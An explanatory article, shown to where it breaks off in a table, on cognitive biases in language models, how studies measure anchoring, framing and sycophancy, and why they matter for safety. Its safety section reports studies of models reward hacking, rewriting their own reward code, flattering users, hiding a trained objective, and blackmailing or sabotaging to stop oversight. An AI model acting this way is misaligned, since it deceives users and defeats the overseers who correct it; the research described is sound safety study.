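# Cognitive biases in language models: what they reveal about model reasoning and safety

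## What is a cognitive bias in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, like those behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A cognitive bias in a language model is a systematic shift in its answers caused by a feature of the prompt (the text the model receives) that should not affect them. For example, a model's estimate can move towards a number mentioned in passing. Its choice between two medical programmes can change when the prompt gives the number of people who would die instead of the number who would survive. Psychologists described both effects in people in the 1970s and early 1980s, and researchers who now test models have borrowed their experiments and terms.

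### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. The model itself is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, the parameters, come from training. It takes the whole sequence of tokens and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary: the higher the score, the better that token fits as the next one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

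$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over all candidates. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 percent.

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer. Because of the random draws, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so a single odd answer is not evidence of a bias.

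A language model uses everything in the prompt to compute its scores for possible next tokens. No separate component first sorts the question from the surrounding material, so an irrelevant number two sentences earlier enters the same computation as the question. If the model ignores that number, it is because training made the number's influence small.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to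 predict which answer people prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers with a high predicted preference.

A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a calculation that the model has written out can change the answer that follows. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to techniques like this that use more computing power on intermediate steps. The model generates a chain of thought by the same next-token procedure as any other text, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer, even though it reads like an account of how the model got there.

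### Anchoring and framing in people

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) argued that people estimate uncertain quantities using a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, that are mostly useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. One is to start from an initial value and adjust it. People usually adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates. This pull of an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand is called anchoring.

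In their best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in groups that started from 10 and 45 percent in groups that started from 65.

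Someone who knows little about the United Nations may reasonably guess 25 or 45, so no single answer is a mistake. The error is in the difference between the groups. Their members had no reason to differ in what they knew, and they had watched the number come off a wheel, yet their medians were 20 points apart. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

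The starting number can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, and the descending sequence reaches large numbers sooner. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups fell far short. Expertise offers little protection. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards irrelevant random numbers.

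Another result from the 1974 paper is less famous but closer to how researchers now test models. Participants were told that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judged how likely it was that one member was an engineer. With no other information, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. They then read a short description of a man called Dick, written to fit an engineer and a lawyer equally well. Although the description contained no relevant information, they changed their answer to 0.5, whatever the mix of the group.

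Framing concerns choices rather than estimates, so testing it requires a different experiment. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
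|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are described differently, for example as gains or as losses. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording.

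Again, no individual choice is wrong. The sure option and the gamble both save 200 lives on average, and a person may prefer certainty or the chance of saving everyone. But it is inconsistent to prefer certainty when the outcomes are described as people saved and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not depend on where the viewer stands. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

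Inconsistent choices can cost people money even when each choice seems reasonable on its own, as an example from the same paper shows. Respondents faced two decisions at once. In one they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and in the other a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which hardly anyone made, give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the experimenters offered the combined gambles to a new group, all 86 people picked the better one.

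### The same definition for models

Psychologists define cognitive biases as systematic deviations from normative models of judgment, which are standards for how one ought to judge (*Anchors in the Machine*, 2025). The standards for anchoring and framing are simple enough to apply to a language model. According to *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which tests nine biases with multiple-choice scenarios, a sound estimate ignores or corrects for a planted number, and a sound choice stays the same when only the wording changes.

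The definition includes "systematic" because a model's answers vary from run to run anyway, so a bias has to push them in a consistent direction over many questions or many runs. The tester has to judge what "should not affect the answer". This is easy for a number spun on a wheel of fortune and harder for a number that a reader could take as a hint, and researchers disagree about some of the cases in between.

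The definition describes behaviour, without claiming that a model has a human-like mind or that the shift arises as it does in people. Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as a process in which people start from an initial value, adjust it, and stop too soon. A model could show the same pattern of answers without any such process. *Anchors in the Machine* leaves open whether such patterns are human-like responses or distinct properties of models.

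Biases in language models may not closely resemble human ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that all seven models it tested showed anchoring in the same direction as humans but a framing effect in the opposite direction. The test had only five items per bias, but the framing reversal was still statistically reliable. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy human psychology from human text.

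### One prompt and its matched control

To show that a number moved an answer, one needs to know what the answer would have been without it. A matched control is the same prompt without the biasing feature. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, use an unusually strict version. They put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine in front of a factual question, and in the control they keep the sentence and replace only the number with a string of X's. One of their questions has a true answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. With illustrative wording, a high-anchor prompt on these numbers looks like this:

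> A slot machine shows the number 49. How many days does the Moon take to travel once around the Earth? A: 15, B: 19, C: 23, D: 27, E: 31, F: 36, G: 40, H: 45, I: 49. Reply with the letter only.

And its matched control:

> A slot machine shows the number XX. How many days does the Moon take to travel once around the Earth? A: 15, B: 19, C: 23, D: 27, E: 31, F: 36, G: 40, H: 45, I: 49. Reply with the letter only.

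The control replaces the number with a string of X's that takes up the same number of tokens. Deleting the whole sentence would make a weaker control, because it would also shorten the prompt and remove the odd opening remark about gambling, and either change might affect the answer. The control still includes 49 among the options, so its presence there cannot explain a difference in the answers.

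Since the model replies with a single letter, the researchers can read the probability of every option directly instead of collecting hundreds of replies. Suppose the three candidates from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, stand for 27, 49 and 15 days, and the slot-machine number raises the score of 49 from 1 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. The probability of 27 drops from 67 to 57 percent, and that of 49 rises from 24 to 35 percent. A program that always prints the most probable letter would still print the letter for 27 days, the right answer, so a tester who looked only at the printed answers would miss the shift.

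The experiment covered 100 questions and four models from the Qwen and Llama families. In every model, low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it.

### Human biases, assistant biases and format biases

Anchoring and the framing effect are known human biases. Researchers looked for them in language models because the human experiments already existed, and most of those experiments are short written questions that fit into a prompt with little change.

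Sycophancy has a different background. It means agreeing with, or flattering, the user where the evidence does not support it. Somebody asks for the capital of Australia, adds that it is surely Sydney, and the model goes along. The matched control is the question without the opinion. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, report that reasoning models, too, frequently agree with incorrect suggestions from users. Training an assistant on human feedback gives agreement an obvious way in, since people who compare two answers may like the one that takes their side, and the training then rewards it. (How much of the behaviour really starts there is a matter for experiments on base and post-trained models.)

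Sycophancy is also narrower than general credulity. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with the user from deferring to a cited source, and compares prompts in which the same claim comes from the user or from the source.

Format biases come from the layout of the prompt. The standard example is a preference for an option because of its position or letter, such as a preference for the first option. *Anchored Answers* (2025) traced a bias of this kind inside GPT-2, now a very old model. Format biases complicate multiple-choice studies of other biases, because if the anchor value were always option A, a preference for A would look exactly like anchoring. Owusu and colleagues therefore averaged each question over 20 random orders of the options when they measured behaviour.

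These groups overlap. People also show order effects, and Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, count positional bias among the cognitive biases. They also criticize studies of language models for often confusing cognitive effects with biases and overlooking that an effect may serve a function. A single prompt can also trigger two biases at once. If a user writes "I'd guess 49 days", the model's answer may drift towards 49 because the number appears in the prompt or because the user believes it. Telling these apart requires another comparison, such as a prompt in which the same number appears on a slot machine.

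Paper titles can also mislead a newcomer, because "anchor" doesn't always refer to the influence of an irrelevant number. The "anchored" answers in GPT-2 relate to option positions, and "sycophantic anchors" are sentences in a chain of thought that commit the model to agreeing with the user.

### Social prejudice and factual error

In public debate, "bias" in AI usually means prejudice, where a model treats people worse because of their sex, ethnicity or religion. The symposium *Dimensions of Bias In Language Models* (2026), at the annual convention of the Association for Psychological Science, lists linguistic, cognitive and social bias side by side, which is a sensible way to separate them. The same method can test for both prejudice and cognitive bias. For example, a researcher can change only the name on a job application and use the original as a matched control. Read literally, the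 definition of a cognitive bias would even cover prejudice found this way. But prejudice concerns fairness between groups of people, so studying it requires a standard of fairness, whereas anchoring is a fault even when the question doesn't involve people, such as a question about the Moon.

A factual error is different from a bias. If a model answers "40 days" both with and without the slot-machine number, it is wrong about the Moon, but the number has not biased it. A model can also be biased without making an error, as when the right option loses probability but remains the most likely. According to Owusu and colleagues, earlier work by two of them found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence stay susceptible even when they are accurate.

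A model that is good at avoiding intuitive mistakes can still be biased. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* asked a decision model called Jev nine questions from the cognitive reflection test, 500 times each. The obvious answer to each question is wrong, and Jev chose the correct option every time. But when Jev had to set a prison sentence between three and nine months, its average sentence changed with an irrelevant dice roll in the prompt, and generally rose with the roll for rolls of five or more.

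## Why study these biases for the sake of safety?

There are four independent arguments that people who worry about serious harm from AI should study even biases with harmless effects, such as shifting an estimate of the Moon's orbital period by a few days. Some of these arguments are much better than others.

### A bias with a known cause

When a model recommends a drug or rejects a job application, usually nobody knows what determined its answer. Researchers can try to find out by asking the model, reading its chain of thought, or inspecting its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each method gives an explanation, but someone who doesn't already know the cause can't tell whether the explanation is right.

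Planting a bias in a prompt lets testers check a method of explanation against a known cause. The argument assumes that if adding a slot-machine number to a prompt moves a model's estimates away from those of the matched control, the tester knows that the number moved them. It also assumes that a good method of explanation finds causes, so a method that overlooks the number has failed. There is then less reason to trust that method on a drug recommendation, where testers have no known cause to check it against.

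This argument seems sound, though it gives better grounds for distrusting a method that fails on these biases than for trusting one that succeeds. A method that detects a slot-machine number in a two-line prompt may still miss something a model has learned to conceal. The control also doesn't show how the number affected the model's internal processing, so claims about that need further experiments.

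To better approximate concealment, researchers have trained whole objectives into models. One model learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer, and to hide that it did so. Four teams of people investigated that model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) then released an open copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so anyone can test an auditing method on a model whose hidden objective is known.

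### Human biases as a list of places to look

A model can produce an unlimited variety of outputs, so testers need some idea of what kinds of error to look for. Psychologists have a long list of human errors, with an experiment for each kind. If models fail enough like people do, testers who use the list will find real failures sooner than they would by guessing.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tried this on models that write computer code in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They mainly tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that is now obsolete, so the numbers are of historical interest. They took programming problems with known solutions and altered the prompts in ways inspired by four human biases. Two of these biases have not come up yet. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and attribute substitution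 means answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

| Human bias | Change to the prompt | Result for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | An unrelated function with a useless line, such as "return False", comes before the problem | Accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. The useless line appeared in 81% of answers, against 4.5% without the change |
| Anchoring | A similar but faulty function comes before the problem | The faulty function's loop appeared in 32% to 61% of answers when the prompt also gave at least one line of the correct solution |
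| Availability | The task reverses the usual order of operations, for example by adding first and squaring afterwards | Accuracy fell from 50% to 17% |
| Attribute substitution | The requested name of the function contradicts its description, as when a function that adds has "product" in its name | Accuracy fell from 100% to below 5% |

They then used attribute substitution to look for a harmful error. They asked Codex for code to delete every file that imports all of several named software packages. Code that substituted an easier test would check for only one of the packages, and so delete files that the user wanted to keep. Codex wrote correct code for 90 percent of prompts that named one or two packages, but its code deleted the wrong files for at least 80 percent of prompts that named three or more. This is the best evidence for the argument, because a hypothesis from psychology led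 directly to the discovery of a harmful error that is hard to undo.

The analogy with people is loose in places. The "framing" test adds irrelevant code instead of describing the same facts in two ways, so it doesn't test for a framing effect in the strict sense. The errors may also have different causes from the human ones. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that in the code Codex learned from, an unfinished function tends to follow another unfinished function, in which case copying the useless line is good prediction. These differences don't weaken the argument much, because a list of human biases can help researchers find failures without explaining them.

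Testing for more biases hasn't obviously made the results more informative. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found every bias in at least some models. That result is easy to get with 600 pairs of bias and model to check, and it gives little guidance on which findings matter.

The more serious objection is that the list of human biases will miss failures that people don't have. Jones and Steinhardt concede this and call for additional methods that don't rely on a comparison with people or any other known system. One such failure, emergent misalignment, has since become well known. Researchers trained a model further on a narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. It is hard to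 see which experiment on human judgment would have suggested looking for this problem, and a model could pass every test on the list and still have it.

Knowledge of biases also helps attackers, who can exploit them to cause errors or to weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Sycophancy as a mild form of cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how the score works, without doing what the developers wanted. A coding model might, for instance, make its program exit before the tests run. The argument that sycophancy belongs in the same category, and therefore deserves attention as a warning sign, goes like this:

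1. Preference training rewards a model for answers that people approve of.
2. People sometimes approve of agreement more than of truth.
3. A model that has learned to agree with mistaken users has therefore exploited a flaw in its training signal.
4. A model that learns mild exploits becomes more likely to attempt serious ones.

So sycophancy would be an early and easily observed stage of something worse.

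Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, report that human feedback can favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly lists sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking.

It is less clear whether models actually become sycophantic by this route. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. Once the models had learned from examples of good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. If most sycophancy comes from predicting text and imitating examples, then most of it isn't an exploit of the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies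 Sycophancy* (2026) argues instead that preference training strengthens the behaviour through a learned reward that favours agreement. The two accounts could be true of different models.

The best-known support for the claim that mild exploits lead to serious ones is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, the experimenters trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. In new situations, some models then rewrote the code that computed their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than one percent of cases. Neither retraining the models on tasks without gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

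A rate below one percent is still notable for this kind of act, which no one had taught the models. But the models had practised a series of exploits, so the result doesn't show how much sycophancy alone contributes. Uuk and colleagues rate the study as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, partly because ordinary training may never contain such a curriculum.

Later experiments give qualified support to the idea that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. They then put the model in scenarios where it could, for example, frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not. However, when the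 training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models cheated just as readily in training but afterwards scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The effect seems to depend on whether the model learns cheating as a kind of wrongdoing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to reward hack scored zero on the main test of misalignment, although one of them sabotaged oversight more often.

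All these models started by cheating on code. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) is the most direct test of sycophancy. It trained several open models on sycophantic answers, then checked, among other things, whether they would lie about facts. Misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. This counts against the idea that sycophancy leads to worse behaviour, though training a model on examples of sycophancy isn't quite the same as rewarding it for discovering that flattery works. Human text also rarely treats agreeing with people as villainy, which may be why sycophancy spreads to other bad behaviour less than cheating does.

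Consistency training gives another reason to doubt that sycophancy and reward hacking belong together. It teaches a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated attempts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven versions of it to models with deliberately induced faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, so a developer who tracked only sycophancy could have drawn the wrong conclusion about reward hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviours and entrenches stable ones.

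### One adviser with millions of clients

If a hundred financial advisers misjudge a share price, some will guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel across all their clients. A single model that advises the same clients may err in the same direction every time. A shift too small to matter in one conversation can therefore matter a great deal across a population if many people consult the same model, its biases push their decisions the same way, and switching to another company's model doesn't help much because the models share their errors.

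The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that each answer is wrong by a shared amount $b$ plus an individual error $\varepsilon_i$ that averages zero. The average error over $n$ answers is then

$$\bar{e} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

With more and more independent answers the second term shrinks towards zero, and $b$ stays where it was.

Models from different companies may share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, so better models may not restore diversity. But a third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible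 than others, and even models with nothing in common would tend to choose those. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no bias. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Two programs that picked probabilities uniformly at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. This is because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Stronger evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated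 how likely events were, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The mean of their forecasts would still be about 11 points too high on average.

The argument also depends on the bias, and is strongest for biases that have the same direction whoever is asking, like the tendency to overestimate how likely events are. Different users mention different numbers, so anchoring errors go in the same direction only when many people supply the same anchor, such as the asking price in an advertisement. Sycophancy pushes each user towards what that user already believed, so across a population it would strengthen disagreements more than it would shift the average.

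Even then, people have to act on what the model tells them. Spiro found no sign that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved towards the models' views after the launch of ChatGPT, beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer. In hiring, though, a firm may let the model decide. Kim and colleagues simulated a market where each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the damage from shared errors.

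### From small shifts to severe risks

Most bias experiments use vignettes, short invented scenarios with a question at the end. On the evidence so far, a changed answer about an imaginary disease tells us very little about the risk of catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies relevant to loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Many used scenarios far more elaborate than a vignette, but none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. An anchoring score is further removed from that risk than any of them. This limitation matters much less when researchers plant a bias to check a model's explanations, because the check requires a known cause and doesn't assume that the bias itself is dangerous.

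Another objection is that the gravest scenarios involve a system that pursues its own goals, and a model can be biased without having any. Anchoring doesn't suggest a goal, and even sycophancy may not be an attempt to win approval. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that the internal activity of an ordinary assistant model was closer to a pattern of avoiding conflict than to one of seeking approval. Bias tests are therefore a poor way to find out whether a model has hidden goals. But a model can do plenty of harm without a goal. Codex wrote code that would have deleted the wrong files for anyone who ran it, even though deleting them served no goal.

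## How are the biases measured, and how large are they in current models?

Researchers measure bias by comparing a model's answers to a prompt and its matched control, but different studies use different formulas for the comparison. This partly explains why two large studies disagree about whether bigger models are less biased. Both studies also tested models that are now old, so their numbers may not apply to current models.

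### The paired-prompt experiment

Malberg and colleagues published a set of tests that other researchers have since reused. In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to set a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers write two templates with gaps for the details. The control template describes the decision, asks which allocation level the manager chooses, and lists eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment template adds one question, which asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.
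2. A language model fills the gaps in the control template with a job, a company and a task that contains no numbers. Software copies these details into the treatment template and adds an anchor, in this case 87%.
3. The model under test answers the two prompts in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other.
4. A formula converts the two answers into a score.
5. The researchers repeat the test with other situations and other anchors, and average the scores.

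The control is less strict than the slot-machine prompt with a string of X's, because the extra question makes the treatment prompt longer than the control prompt. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests to guard against position bias.

They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens, to zero. The model then almost always writes the most probable token, so they asked each question once and relied on many different questions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which borrowed 30 of their tests, instead asked every version ten times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the answers.

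### The bias score and the anchoring index

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* uses this formula for the bias score:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\bar{a}_T - \bar{a}_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\bar{a}_T$ is the average option number that the model chooses when the biasing feature is present, $\bar{a}_C$ is the average in the control, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is +1 if the feature moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down, so a positive score always means that the model shifts in the same direction as people.

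Suppose that on an 11-point scale with $k = +1$, a model's average choice is 4.0 in the control and 5.5 after it sees an anchor. The score is (5.5 − 4.0)/10 = 0.15. On the budget scale, where neighbouring options are 10 percentage points apart, the anchor has raised the average budget from 30% to 45%.

A low score doesn't always mean a weak bias. A model that allocates 80% without an anchor has little room to move towards 87%. Shifts can also cancel out. If a model scores +0.3 on one test and −0.3 on another, its average is zero even though an irrelevant feature moved both answers. Researchers can drop the signs before averaging, which gives 0.3 here, but then noise also raises the average. If a model has no bias and its answers to any one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 options, the difference between two averages of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.67 options, or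 0.067 on the score. The model's average absolute score would then be about 0.05 from noise alone.

Anchoring has a measure of its own, the anchoring index. It is the gap between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the anchors:

$$A = \frac{E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}}}{x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}}$$

For example, the question about the Moon has anchors of 15 and 49 days. If a model's average estimate is 24 days after the low anchor and 34 days after the high one, the index is (34 − 24)/(49 − 15) = 10/34, or 0.29. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference to the average estimate, and an index of 1 means the average estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For comparison, people's median estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment give an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

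The index works for open-ended estimates in any unit. But it doesn't use a control, so it can't show how much each anchor shifted the estimate. If the model answers 27 days without an anchor, the low anchor lowered the estimate by 3 days and the high one raised it by 7. If the model answers 24 days without an anchor, only the high anchor had any effect. The index is 0.29 in both cases. It also can't measure framing effects, because framing has no anchor values to divide by.

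### Thirty biases in twenty models

The earliest studies gave models questions from psychology experiments. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on classic vignettes and found several human-like errors. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) soon reported that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, so a finding about one model might not hold for its successor.

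Textbooks and websites discuss the classic vignettes at length, so a model may have learned the expected answer to the disease problem without becoming less sensitive to framing in general. Newly written scenarios make this much less likely and allow far more tests.

Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 human biases, ranked them by how many publications on management mention them, and kept the 30 most discussed for which they could design distinct tests. They combined 25 industry groups with eight management jobs each to make 200 situations. For every situation, they generated five tests per bias, for a total of 30,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the details. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

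Their formula differs from the bias score above. In its most common form it divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer:

$$m = k \cdot \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

This exaggerates shifts at the low end of a scale. Ignoring the sign, a move from 10% to 20% counts as 0.50 and a move from 80% to 90% as 0.11, although each covers a tenth of the scale and the other formula would count both as 0.10. An average of 0.39 for anchoring therefore doesn't mean the answers moved by 39% of the scale.

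With that caution, these are the results for seven of the biases, with two of the most capable models of the time shown separately:

| Bias | Meaning | Average of 20 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Wanting more information even if it can't change the decision | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| In-group bias | Favouring members of one's own group | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
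| Survivorship bias | Learning from the successes and overlooking the failures | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Framing effect | Effect of wording on a choice | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Anchoring | Pull of a number on an estimate | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than equal gains | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Bandwagon effect | Going along with the majority | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

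The averages hide large differences. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed almost no loss aversion, while GPT-4o showed a lot. GPT-4o showed no in-group bias, but the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.63. Anchoring scores ran from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B, a small open model, to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. So it makes little sense to call one model more biased than another without naming the bias.

Malberg and colleagues nevertheless compared the models by their average absolute scores and found no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general capability. I would not rely on that comparison, because of how the absolute score treats inconsistency.

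A program that picked options at random had an average score of almost zero, as an unbiased program should, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than any of the 20 models, which scored between 0.32 and 0.41. This is because two random answers usually differ, and the absolute score counts every difference as bias. A weak model that gives erratic answers could therefore get the same absolute score as a strong model with a steady bias. Another problem is that the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had low scores for most biases but failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

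Most biases ran in the same direction as in humans. One exception was status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. On average, the models strongly preferred change. A later experiment at the University of Waterloo found the opposite. According to a Russian news report, *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* (2026), the researchers asked eleven models climate-related questions and described the same option either as the current course or as a new one. In controlled comparisons, the odds that a model recommended an option were 7.5 times higher when it was the status quo. An increase of that size would take an option from 30 to 76 percent of the answers. In one policy scenario, models agreed with the existing plan 70 percent of the time and with the new one 34 percent of the time.

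The two experiments used different models, subjects and wordings, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Results on framing also conflict. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found a reversed framing effect on tests from the same benchmark where older models had moved in the human direction. These results suggest that one test design is not enough to establish the direction of a bias, let alone its size.

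### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the answer a biased person would give. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases. One scenario of this type offers a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11 percent mortality rate and the other with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89 percent of those patients survive, so choosing the second counts as a framing error.

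Software filled each scenario with 25 sets of details and then produced five versions of every prompt, from a bare question to one with instructions and background facts, for a total of 27,500 prompts. The researchers gave these to 45 models, some at several temperatures, and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The models could answer in their own words, so a program searched each answer for the options and used nearby positive and negative words to work out which one the model had endorsed. This step is another possible source of error.

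Averaged across the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Representativeness, which here mostly means judging people by stereotypes, was among the biases the models showed most often. For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked whether a casually dressed man or a formally dressed one was more likely to be a photographer. The expected answer was that it could be either, but the model picked the casually dressed man, while noting that clothing has no definite link to profession.

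These percentages were measured without matched controls, so they mix bias with ignorance and failure to follow the question. A model that doesn't know the population of Florida may give a figure that is far too low whether or not the prompt mentions a small number first, and the test would count that as anchoring. The test can also understate bias, because it counts an answer unrelated to the options as resistance.

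This matters most for the effect of size. The Qwen2.5 family gives a cleaner comparison than the full set of 45, since its seven models have similar training and differ mainly in their number of parameters:

| Parameters (billions) | Biased answers, all eight biases | Anchoring | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 43.7% | 70.4% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% | 44.1% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 40.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
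| 7 | 38.9% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| 14 | 33.7% | 29.7% | 63.5% |
| 32 | 30.6% | 27.7% | 39.8% |
| 72 | 30.6% | 23.9% | 44.2% |

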